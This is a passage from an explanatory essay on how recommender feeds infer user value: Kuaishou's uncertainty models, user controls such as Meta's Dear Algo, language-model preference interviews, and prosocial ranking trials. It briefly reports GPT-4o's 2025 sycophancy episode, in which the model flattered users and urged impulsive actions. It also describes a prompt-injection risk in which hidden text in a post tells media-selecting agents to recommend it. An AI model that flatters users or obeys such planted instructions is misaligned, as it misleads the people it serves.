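In July 2026 another Kuaishou team tried to get more out of behaviour itself. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, start from the fact that behavioural signals often contradict each other. A user may watch one video to the end without liking it, and like another after a few seconds. Ordinary training treats such a pair in the same way as one where every signal agrees. Their system, UAME, gives each video a predicted satisfaction score, μ, and an uncertainty, σ², which is larger when the signals conflict. The probability that video A should rank above video B is

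P(A above B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A's score is 1 point higher and the two uncertainties add up to 1, the probability is 84%. If they add up to 4, it falls to 69%.

UAME then focuses training on the uncertain pairs by multiplying each pair's error by a weight, from 0 for the least uncertain pair in a batch to 2 for the most uncertain. A separate penalty on high uncertainty stops the model from avoiding mistakes by assigning high uncertainty to every pair.

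Both teams ran seven-day live tests on about 5% of traffic. Li and colleagues tested EASQ against the existing system in two parts of the service. Shao and colleagues added UAME to EASQ and, separately, to an older Kuaishou model called EMER.

| Change in live test | EASQ, first setting | EASQ, second setting | UAME added to EMER | UAME added to EASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% | +0.009% | +0.015% |
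| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% | +0.050% | +0.074% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% | +0.030% | +0.221% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% | +1.325% | +1.598% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% | Not reported | Not reported |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% | Not reported | Not reported |

With EASQ, satisfaction and viewing both rose, so Kuaishou didn't lose engagement by improving survey answers. Retention also rose by 0.04% over a week. This is useful because platforms at the workshop had said privately that some of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. The increase is a start, though it can't show whether people stay for longer than a week.

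The rise in satisfaction is harder to interpret because Kuaishou measured it with the same questionnaire it had used for training. People who swipe away within seconds never see the question, so the answers leave out many of the videos people liked least. EASQ's training formula also doesn't correct for non-response. As evidence that the questionnaire is valid, Li and colleagues show that satisfied answers go with above-average engagement and dissatisfied answers with below-average engagement, which suggests people aren't answering at random. But a questionnaire is most useful where it disagrees with engagement, and their general agreement can't show which is right when they differ.

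The evidence on UAME and satisfaction comes from past data. When Shao and colleagues added UAME to EASQ and checked the rankings against questionnaire answers, a satisfying video came first in about 53% of cases, up from 48%. They also found a correlation of 0.65 between the model's uncertainty and the gap between behaviour and answers. Some of this correlation may come from how the gap is measured. If half the signals favour each video in a pair, their average is 0.5, which is half a point from the user's answer whichever video they preferred.

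UAME can detect a problem only when the signals conflict. If a video is hard to resist, people may click on it, watch to the end and share it even if they don't value it. Because these signals agree, UAME is unlikely to detect the problem.

### Inferring value without asking

Some researchers look for one kind of behaviour they can trust as a sign of what users value, and use it to interpret other behaviour. Smitha Milli, who led the Twitter study described earlier, proposed this with Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021). Their trusted signal, or anchor, was Twitter's "see less often" button. People rarely press it, but those who do almost certainly did not value the post.

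The simplest version of the idea rests on two assumptions. People press the button only on posts they don't value, and the chance that they press it on such a post is the same whatever else they did with it. Then:

share of posts not valued = rate of button presses on these posts / rate of button presses on all unvalued posts

Suppose users press the button on 1 in every 1,000 posts they don't value. If they press it on 1 in 10,000 posts they liked, about 10% of the liked posts were not valued. If they press it on 4 in 10,000 posts they clicked on, about 40% of those posts were not valued. The company can then tell, without a survey, that a like is much better evidence of value than a click.

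The second assumption is the weak one, because someone who has just written an angry reply may be more likely to look for the button than someone who scrolled past in boredom. The model would then underestimate the value of replies and overestimate the value of boring posts, unless it allowed for this difference. Milli, Belli and Hardt applied their method to data from millions of Twitter users, but they evaluated the results qualitatively because they had no direct measure of value for comparison.

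Negative feedback has also been useful, even though it is rare. A 2022 Facebook analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook added a prediction of these negative reactions to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%.

Another candidate for a trustworthy signal is the decision to come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that an impulse brings people back soon and then fades, while real usefulness brings them back for much longer. In their model, each past visit raises the rate of future visits through two separate effects:

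rate of visits = usual rate + impulse effect (fades quickly) + utility effect (fades slowly)

Suppose the impulse effect halves every 12 hours and the utility effect every 10 days. An evening of gossip starts with an impulse effect of 0.8 and a utility effect of 0.1, while an evening of cookery lessons starts with 0.1 and 0.4.

| Extra visits per day | Gossip | Cookery lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 0.90 | 0.50 |
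| After 1 day | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| After 10 days | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A company that looked only at the next few hours would choose gossip, but one that looked at the whole pattern of visits could separate the two effects and choose the lessons. The timing of visits is more informative here than return visits were in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where they showed only that a service was worth something, because everyone who gained anything came back.

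Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two effects can be told apart if people behave as the model assumes, and tested the method on artificial data. Real people also form habits, and the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested that these can last for weeks. Such a habit would look like utility in this model, even if the person wanted to break it.

Trials on real services have had mixed results. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) added to Pinterest's ranking a prediction of whether a user would save an item and return to it, mostly within a week. In a two-month test with 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1%. Returning to a saved recipe takes some intention, so it is better evidence of value than opening the app out of boredom. But Jiang and colleagues point out that people who return quickly may already be more active.

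A smaller trial on the film site MovieLens found no such benefit. Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, compared six recommenders among 1,508 users over at least a month. The one designed to bring users back had no significant effect on whether they returned, and users tended to have a lower opinion of it. A recommender that predicted users' actions engaged them more than one that predicted their ratings, but it also led to more low ratings, more clicks on "not interested" and more effort spent browsing. A recommender that learned from both actions and ratings kept the higher engagement without the extra browsing effort.

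### When people approve of the wrong thing

Explicit feedback can also mislead a company, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

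Among several changes, the update had added a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings had probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer when they read it. Someone who asks whether to leave a steady job for a risky business may well approve of an enthusiastic reply, and only find out months later whether the advice was good. Kuaishou's question has a similar weakness, since it appears while the video is still playing. Both collect stated preferences before people have had time to form considered ones.

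OpenAI's checks before the release relied on similar evidence. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test specifically for flattery and released it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements, even when user tests look good.

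## What happens when users state their wishes directly?

A survey lets people answer only the question the company chose to ask. Someone who wants fewer videos about a disease, or more posts from her sister, needs a control, such as a button, setting or text box, that changes what the system shows next. Like surveys, controls collect stated preferences, but the user chooses the subject and when to raise it.

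### Buttons and settings

Meta's *User Control* page, updated in March 2026, lists about twenty controls for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. "Not interested" applies to one recommended post, while "mute" hides an account without unfollowing it. A vegetarian can hide suggested posts that contain the word "steak". People can also stop Facebook's suggested posts for 30 days, keep political posts out of their recommendations, or switch to a feed that shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. The daily time limit is only a reminder, so it is much weaker than the limits that Allcott and colleagues tested.

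Other platforms offer a different mix of controls. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, found nine common types across YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Moy concluded that the controls are quite limited and that outsiders know little about how they change a feed.

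People use these controls far less often than they like or watch things. Meta (2022) said its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons gave it fewer examples to learn from than likes and other interactions, which number in the billions. One reason is that many people don't know the buttons exist. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, 44% of whom had never heard of its "Not interested" button. Of those who had, 83% had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations.

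It is harder to establish whether the buttons work, and the two main tests on YouTube had conflicting results. Ricks and McCrosky ran the larger one for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and published it in 2022 as *Does This Button Work?* More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing in the control group. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos to each group.

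| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used one method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Selecting "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage.

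The gap between 11% and 88% probably arises because the automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and had watched little else, whereas a real person presses it occasionally and has years of viewing history. So the button may work for someone patient enough to keep pressing it. Few people are, and in Mozilla's survey about 39% of respondents felt that YouTube's controls had made no difference. YouTube objected that it never meant the controls to block whole topics, since that could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable design choice, but a user who rejects a video about a plane crash may well want to see no more videos about plane crashes.

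Some buttons also have only a temporary effect. When Facebook introduced "Show less" in 2022, it said that pressing the button would "temporarily decrease" a post's ranking score, as Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* reports. The company has since renamed the two buttons "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). The new names are arguably more honest, because "Show less" sounds like an order, while "Not interested" sounds like information that the company may or may not act on.

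A journalist at The Markup describes going through their son's YouTube page, with his permission, and choosing "Don't recommend channel" on one objectionable video after another. The journalist calls this "hand-to-hand combat with the algorithm" and would rather pick a recommender from a menu, such as one that excludes hateful videos or one made by a favourite chess channel.

### Writing to the algorithm

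Some Threads users began addressing posts to "dear threads algo" before Meta built a feature for doing so. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credited them with the idea, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. Meta now has plain-language or topic controls on three of its services.

| | Who got it, and when | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
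| Dear Algo (Threads) | Four countries, February 2026 | Writes a public post asking for more or less of something |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Reels in December 2025, main feed in June 2026 | Edits a list of topics that Meta has inferred, and adds others |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Announced on 13 October 2026 | Edits a similar list, or describes preferences in their own words |

Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example request "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts." A request changes the user's feed for three days, which suits someone following a basketball game or avoiding spoilers for a TV series. Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told users that the change should take effect within minutes and that a label would mark the posts they saw because of it.

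Facebook's version is more conversational. Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* that users can open it from the menu on any post and type what they want more or less of. Facebook may ask follow-up questions, and Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session. Because a language model interprets the text, a request can in principle include a reason or condition that users couldn't express by choosing from a list of topics.

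Meta combines these requests with the behavioural data it already uses. According to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), Facebook temporarily gives extra weight to a topic that a user adds. On Threads, the request also expires, but Hayes explained that if users engage with lots of the posts they asked for, that "should teach the main algo" to keep showing such posts.

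Apps also reject some requests. Hayes said Threads does so mainly because the user wants something the app doesn't allow or recommend, or because it doesn't yet have enough posts on the subject. Instagram found no results when a reporter tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. The app did accept "sponsored content" and "AI", though the reporter suspected that "AI" would remove videos about AI, not videos made with it.

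A more popular request is also missing. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Instagram users still could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. When Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, previewed new ways of opening the control that month, the most popular comments under his post asked for this, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Instagram does have a separate "Following" view that leaves out recommended posts, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, but people have to find it, and using it doesn't change the main feed.

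Mosseri has acknowledged the loss. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* quotes him as writing that choosing whom to follow used to be a meaningful way for people to shape their experience, but that it "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. Topic controls give back only part of this. A user can ask for more cookery, but the feed presumably still ranks cookery videos by predicted engagement, so she may get the most gripping ones when she wanted the most useful. Letting users choose moods, "vibes" and types of content as well as topics might help, and Meta plans to do this on Instagram, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*.

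The article in Social Media Today predicts that hardly anyone will use the control, because people want convenience, and says Meta is counting on this, but it offers no data. The history of "Not interested" suggests that lack of awareness is at least as big an obstacle. Instagram is trying to address that with prototypes that open the control when a user pulls down the feed or swipes up on a video.

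### When behaviour contradicts the request

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, asks what a platform should do when a user's instruction conflicts with what the user does next. Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

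If a platform treats a user's instruction as one more signal, the user's behaviour can outweigh it. Suppose a woman asks for fewer disaster videos, and the system subtracts 0.15 from the score of each one. A week later a river floods near her home and she watches several clips. The system then predicts that she will engage more with the next one, which can raise its score enough to cancel the deduction.

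| | Report on a local election | Disaster video |
|---|---|---|
| Before her request | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After her request | 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |
| After she watches the flood clips | 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 |

The disaster videos are back at the top even though the user's request is still in force. Nothing has malfunctioned, but to her it looks as if the platform ignored her.

Temporary requests create the opposite difficulty for people who ask for something they find hard to choose. Ruth, the reader who enjoys gossip but says she wants foreign news, could ask Threads for foreign news and get three days of it. If she scrolls past most of it to reach the gossip, the request expires and the main algorithm is no more likely to show her foreign news than before. Threads tries out her stated preference briefly, then lets her revealed preference decide whether it lasts. This works well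 for someone following a basketball game, but badly for someone like Ruth, who made the request to change what she does in the evening.

Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last as long as the platform promised, unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article should not end it early. The platform should let people suspend a single inferred interest while keeping the rest, and should explain what it will show instead. It could still adjust its response to softer "show less" requests based on behaviour, as long as users understand that it does. A general reset isn't enough, because the system starts learning from behaviour again and may rebuild the interest the user wanted to remove.

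This seems right for removals. Someone who says "stop" has usually already seen what the platform shows them based on their behaviour, so the company learns little from more of that behaviour. It also fits the compromise in which people can change an instruction, but not on impulse. The case is weaker for requests to see more of something. A user who asks for opera and then skips every aria for a month may have learned something about themselves, and the platform could reasonably ask whether to continue.

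Strict removal also hides posts that users didn't ask to remove, because software often misjudges what a post is about. Engadget's reporter asked Instagram for snowboarding and got a skiing clip labelled "snowboarding". Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are about disasters, and the software recognises 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. A strict ban would then hide 90 disaster posts and 198 posts about something else, perhaps including a flood warning. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect and wants platforms to show users how they interpreted a request, so that users can correct it. TikTok avoids the problem by telling users that its topic controls won't eliminate a subject entirely.

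Outsiders could check whether platforms keep such promises. Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often compared with a suitable baseline. European law already requires platforms to explain how users can influence their recommendations, but a platform can clearly explain a control that does very little.

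### Choosing the most informative question

With controls, users have to know what to ask for. In preference elicitation, the system instead chooses questions or tasks to find out what a person wants. Active preference elicitation chooses each question based on how much the answer is likely to reveal.

Information theory provides the usual measure. If p is the probability of each possible taste profile, the system's uncertainty about a user, in bits, is

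H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the expected value of a question is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it.

Suppose a new user is equally likely to be a fan of news, cookery, sport or comedy. These four profiles amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. The question "Do you want to learn something or unwind?" might separate the news and cookery fans from the sport and comedy fans. Either answer leaves two profiles, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question yields 1 bit of information. "Do you follow a sports team?" separates the sport fans from the other three groups. There is a 1 in 4 chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty. A no leaves three profiles, or 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this question yields only 0.81 bits.

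This assumes that people answer correctly. If they answer the first question correctly only 90% of the time, their answer no longer rules anything out. After "learn something", news and cookery each have a 45% chance, and sport and comedy each still have 5%. The information gained from the question falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

| Question | Answers always right | Answers right 90% of the time |
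|---|---|---|
| Splits the profiles two and two | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Splits the profiles three and one | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |

A broad question can therefore be worse than a narrow one if people answer it less reliably. Everyone knows whether they follow a team, but many people would like to think that they go online to learn. If people always answered the sports question correctly, an error rate of about 3% on the learning question would cancel its advantage. Social desirability bias affects which question is worth asking, as well as how far to trust the answer.

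A better rule than asking the most informative question is to ask the one expected to improve recommendations most, and to stop once the improvement is no longer worth the user's time. A question that separates opera lovers from ballet lovers, for example, doesn't help an app that carries neither. A choice between items can also serve as a question, as when Besbes and colleagues' policy offers each newcomer one popular item and one niche item.

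### Interviews by language model

The arithmetic above needs a list of profiles and questions written in advance. A language model can generate questions during the conversation and handle answers that fit no list. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, first released in 2023. They used GPT-4 to interview people about their preferences, including which online articles they would like to read. Depending on the version, the interview used open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented examples for the person to judge. A model then used the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases.

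The interviews often led to better predictions than people's own written instructions or labelled examples. People also found the interviews less effort, and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is useful if the interviewer is helping people notice what they already care about, but there is a risk that it is putting ideas into their heads, and a transcript would look much the same either way.

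The test compared predictions with people's judgements of whether they would want an article, so it measured only stated preferences. An interview could score well even if people did not go on to read the articles they said they wanted.

Language models do not automatically ask the most informative question. In *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes several questions, estimates how much the answer to each would narrow down the possibilities (its information gain), and asks the best one. This did substantially better than telling the model to ask good questions, both in Twenty Questions and in working out a user's preferences. But the simulated users were language models, which are more patient and consistent than people.

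Interviews seem most promising for people who know what they value but not which items offer it, like two participants in Kim and colleagues' study. Facebook's follow-up questions are a simple form of interview on a very large service. A useful trial there would compare interviewed users with users who weren't interviewed, asking both groups some weeks later whether they were glad of what they had seen.

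### An agent that chooses for the user

Lazar and colleagues go further and argue that a language-model agent should choose media for the user. The user would describe their goals and values in ordinary language, and the agent would search the open web and select what matches. The agent would not need a platform's records of everyone's clicks. Because it could discuss preferences with the user, it could work towards the preferences they hold after reflection. If the user could also take their instructions to another provider, platforms would lose some of their power over what people see.

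Lazar and colleagues identify several technical obstacles, though they regard none as prohibitive. The agent has to find good candidates without a central store of behavioural data, and running a language model over thousands of posts is expensive. The agent also has to model preferences reliably and resist prompt injection, meaning instructions to the agent hidden inside a post. For example, an advertiser might add invisible text telling every agent that reads the post to recommend it.

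Depending on an agent also poses risks for the individual user. Someone who reads only what an agent selects can't easily notice what it left out, so the agent's mistaken idea of their tastes could last for years. The same problem arises when a platform never shows a niche item to the people who would enjoy it. An agent could reduce the risk by including some items from outside the user's profile and by listing a sample of what it rejected. People might also get out of practice at finding and judging sources themselves, though a conventional feed already does most of that work for them.

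An agent might improve privacy by needing less surveillance of behaviour, but people would also tell it things it couldn't learn from their clicks. The instruction "Fewer baby videos, because I had a miscarriage" would help the agent, but it is also a very sensitive record. On Threads, a Dear Algo request is a public post, so anyone who includes the reason shares it with the public as well as the company. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise advertisements as well as content. An agent that ran on the user's own device and kept its notes there would address much of this privacy concern.

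The hardest objection is that the company that provides the agent has the same reasons as a platform to favour engagement if it earns its money from advertising or long sessions. Users would find its influence harder to detect in a conversation than in a ranked list. Meta already offers an agent, Muse, which can send emails, book travel and make purchases, as Sunil notes. If Muse also chose what people read, Meta would keep the power it has now. A subscription removes the advertising motive, but an agent trained on users' approval might still learn to flatter them, as GPT-4o did, and select articles that match their views.

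An agent also has to decide which preferences to serve, just as the feed did. If Ruth tells her agent that she wants foreign news and then asks it for gossip every evening, it can at least ask her what to do. The proposal is therefore most convincing as an optional filter, with instructions that the user can read, edit and take elsewhere. So far, only arguments support letting the agent make the whole selection. Testing that would need a long trial in which real users could compare the agent's selection with an ordinary feed.

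### Users who steer the system

People also deliberately signal their wishes to the algorithm through their behaviour. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they had built. They told some participants that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour in everyday life to steer recommendations. Some ignore things they enjoy to avoid getting too many of them.

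This undermines the usual assumption that people's behaviour reveals their preferences. If a man skips a song he loves to avoid a week of the same singer, the skip looks like dislike. If another man likes a charity's post to keep such posts coming, he is making a request, but the platform counts it as engagement. The error also depends on what people believe about the algorithm, so it could change overnight after a news story about how the ranking works. If a company announced that it would give saves more weight, it would probably get more of them, and each save would be weaker evidence of what the user wants.

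Users can also steer their feeds together. Hayes explained that when users repost a Dear Algo request, they are effectively "asking Threads for the same change". A musician with a million followers could write "Dear algo, show me more posts about my new album" and ask them all to repost it. This is very different from using a network of fake accounts, because each follower who reposts the request has consented. But a political campaign could use the same method in the last three days before an election. Threads could limit the effect by applying such requests only to the feeds of people who repost them and not counting them as evidence that a subject is popular.

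Better controls should make some of this steering unnecessary. The man who skips his favourite singer has no button for "I love this, but once a week is enough". If he could type that and rely on the service to follow it, he could listen to the song, and the company would get a more accurate record of what he likes.

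## Can a social media feed be ranked for the public good?

A feed could give every user exactly what they asked for and still do harm. Suppose most people on a social network enjoy posts that mock the other political party. Showing them more of these posts pleases them but may make the country more hostile, which also affects people who don't use the network. Users have little reason to consider that harm when they press a button or answer a survey. If a company wants its ranking to account for it, the value function needs a term for societal value as well as predictions of what each user will do or say.

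### From a value to a ranking term

Before a feed can be ranked for a goal like "healthy democracy", somebody has to define that goal in terms of what a post says. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) turned social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into an objective for a feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to real feeds on X. The approach has four steps.

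1. **Define the value.** Piccardi and colleagues took eight threats to democracy from earlier research: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of politicised facts.
2. **Score the posts.** A language model counts how many of the eight each political post expresses, which gives a score from 0 to 8.
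3. **Check the scores.** Researchers compare the model's scores with human judgements. In earlier tests, the model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.
4. **Rerank.** The system moves posts up or down according to their scores.

The simplest way to rerank is to subtract a penalty:

score = engagement score − (weight × number of threats expressed)

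In the opening section, posts X and Y had engagement scores of 0.20 and 0.34. Suppose Y expresses five of the eight threats and X expresses none. With a weight of 0.01 per threat, Y's score falls to 0.29 and Y still ranks above X. With a weight of 0.04, Y's score falls to 0.14 and X ranks first. As with replies and survey answers, the company has to choose the weight.

Piccardi and colleagues used a stricter rule in their main test. They pushed a post far down the feed if it expressed at least four threats, however engaging it was. Chenyan Jia, who worked on both projects, told Northeastern University that they "didn't remove anything" because removal might raise concerns about censorship. But people's exposure to these posts fell by 91%, so for most readers the effect was close to removal.

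### Posts that both sides like

Bridging instead favours items that opposing groups both approve of. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see the same two posts.

| | Liberals who like it | Conservatives who like it | Total likes | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a conservative senator | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4% |
| Neighbours repairing a flooded school | 35 | 30 | 65 | 30% |

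Ranking by total likes puts the joke first, while ranking by the lower of the two camps' approval rates puts the school first, although fewer people like it. Using rates instead of totals also keeps the larger camp from deciding the order alone. X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, which lets users add corrections and context to posts, and Meta has used a version to rank comments.

Some researchers also use "bridging" for qualities of the text, such as compassion, curiosity and careful reasoning. Posts with these qualities don't always please both camps. A compassionate post about migrants may please only one, and a video of a spectacular goal may please both without containing any compassion.

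Approval from both sides doesn't make a post true. A careful report that a candidate lost an election would rank low by this measure if the candidate's supporters refused to believe it. Jason Burton and colleagues separated agreement from accuracy in a two-stage experiment, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts arguing about six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on these topics, read three posts per topic chosen by one of five rankings, and stated their beliefs again.

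Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. To make people's factual judgements more accurate, the researchers needed another ranking, which favoured posts they expected to improve the group's accuracy. People who saw the posts that their own side had approved of ended up with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet they rated these posts as more insightful. A survey asking whether a post was insightful would therefore have favoured the ranking that misled people most. The experiment measured beliefs straight after a very short feed, so it can't show whether the changes last.

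### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test so far. The researchers invited other teams to design rankings that might improve relations between groups, had a panel of experts judge the entries, and tested three of them alongside two rankings of their own. The 9,386 participants were American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an unchanged feed or one of the five rankings, which a browser extension applied from September 2024 to February 2025.

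- **Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments by their average score for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but subtracted points for qualities such as fearmongering, moral outrage, insults and threats.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
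- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, matched to the topics in each person's feed.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. It differs from disagreement over policy. The researchers asked people to rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and to say how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table shows the effect of each ranking compared with the unchanged feed. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

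| | Polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |
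| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **−0.20** | **+0.32** |

Polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a random person with an unchanged one about 50.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, although this result on its own is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

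Such a small effect could be a fluke, especially as the researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes. If the rankings did nothing and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten would still look significant about 40% of the time. But chance is a less likely explanation because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and people's general trust in others also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100.

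Only two rankings had a significant effect on polarisation on their own: Add News, and the one that promoted bridging posts while demoting toxic ones. Uprank Bridging, which only promoted bridging posts, did not, possibly because a post can be both moving and hostile. For example, a personal story that ends in an attack on immigrants might score 0.7 for bridging qualities, 0.6 for manipulative ones such as fearmongering, and 0.4 for toxicity, while a plain explanation of immigration law scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging puts the story first. The other ranking subtracts half of the manipulation and toxicity scores, which leaves the story at 0.2 and the explanation at 0.4, so the explanation ranks higher. However, the difference between the effects of these two rankings was too small to rule out chance.

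Diverse Approval is closest to the definition of bridging as approval from both sides, but it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. This is only weak evidence against bridging, because the ranking relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the researchers had not systematically validated. A platform could instead use its own users' actual approvals.

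### Less hostility, but a worse experience

Polarisation fell, but users reported worse experiences on the sites. Stray and colleagues asked whether people had recently experienced a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. Answers became less favourable by 0.038 standard deviations, slightly more than the fall in polarisation. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of this decline. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that news can be depressing and that posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant. Some of the inserted posts may also have replaced posts that people valued.

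The ranking that demoted toxic posts looks most promising, since it reduced polarisation with no clear loss of satisfaction. Add News, which was meant to increase people's knowledge of the news, is harder to defend because participants became no better at telling real headlines from altered ones. None of the five rankings significantly changed well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

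People in the study used these sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day, so small changes in minutes are large in percentage terms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook, or about 7%, and by 0.2 minutes on Reddit, or about 11%. It rose by 0.32 minutes on X, also about 11%. A company would not see the loss on Facebook as small, since Kuaishou reported a gain of 0.4% in time spent as a success. The rise on X is more encouraging, because it shows that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always hold people's attention as well as possible. In such cases, a more prosocial ranking could benefit both the company and the public.

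The overall figures for time probably describe the two Uprank Bridging rankings better than they describe all five rankings. For all three sites, they are almost identical to the figures that Stray and colleagues report for those two rankings combined. On X, the overall figure is a rise of 0.32 minutes, but a simple average of the five rankings' effects is a rise of only 0.13. Diverse Approval would probably reduce time spent on X.

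### Switching the algorithm off

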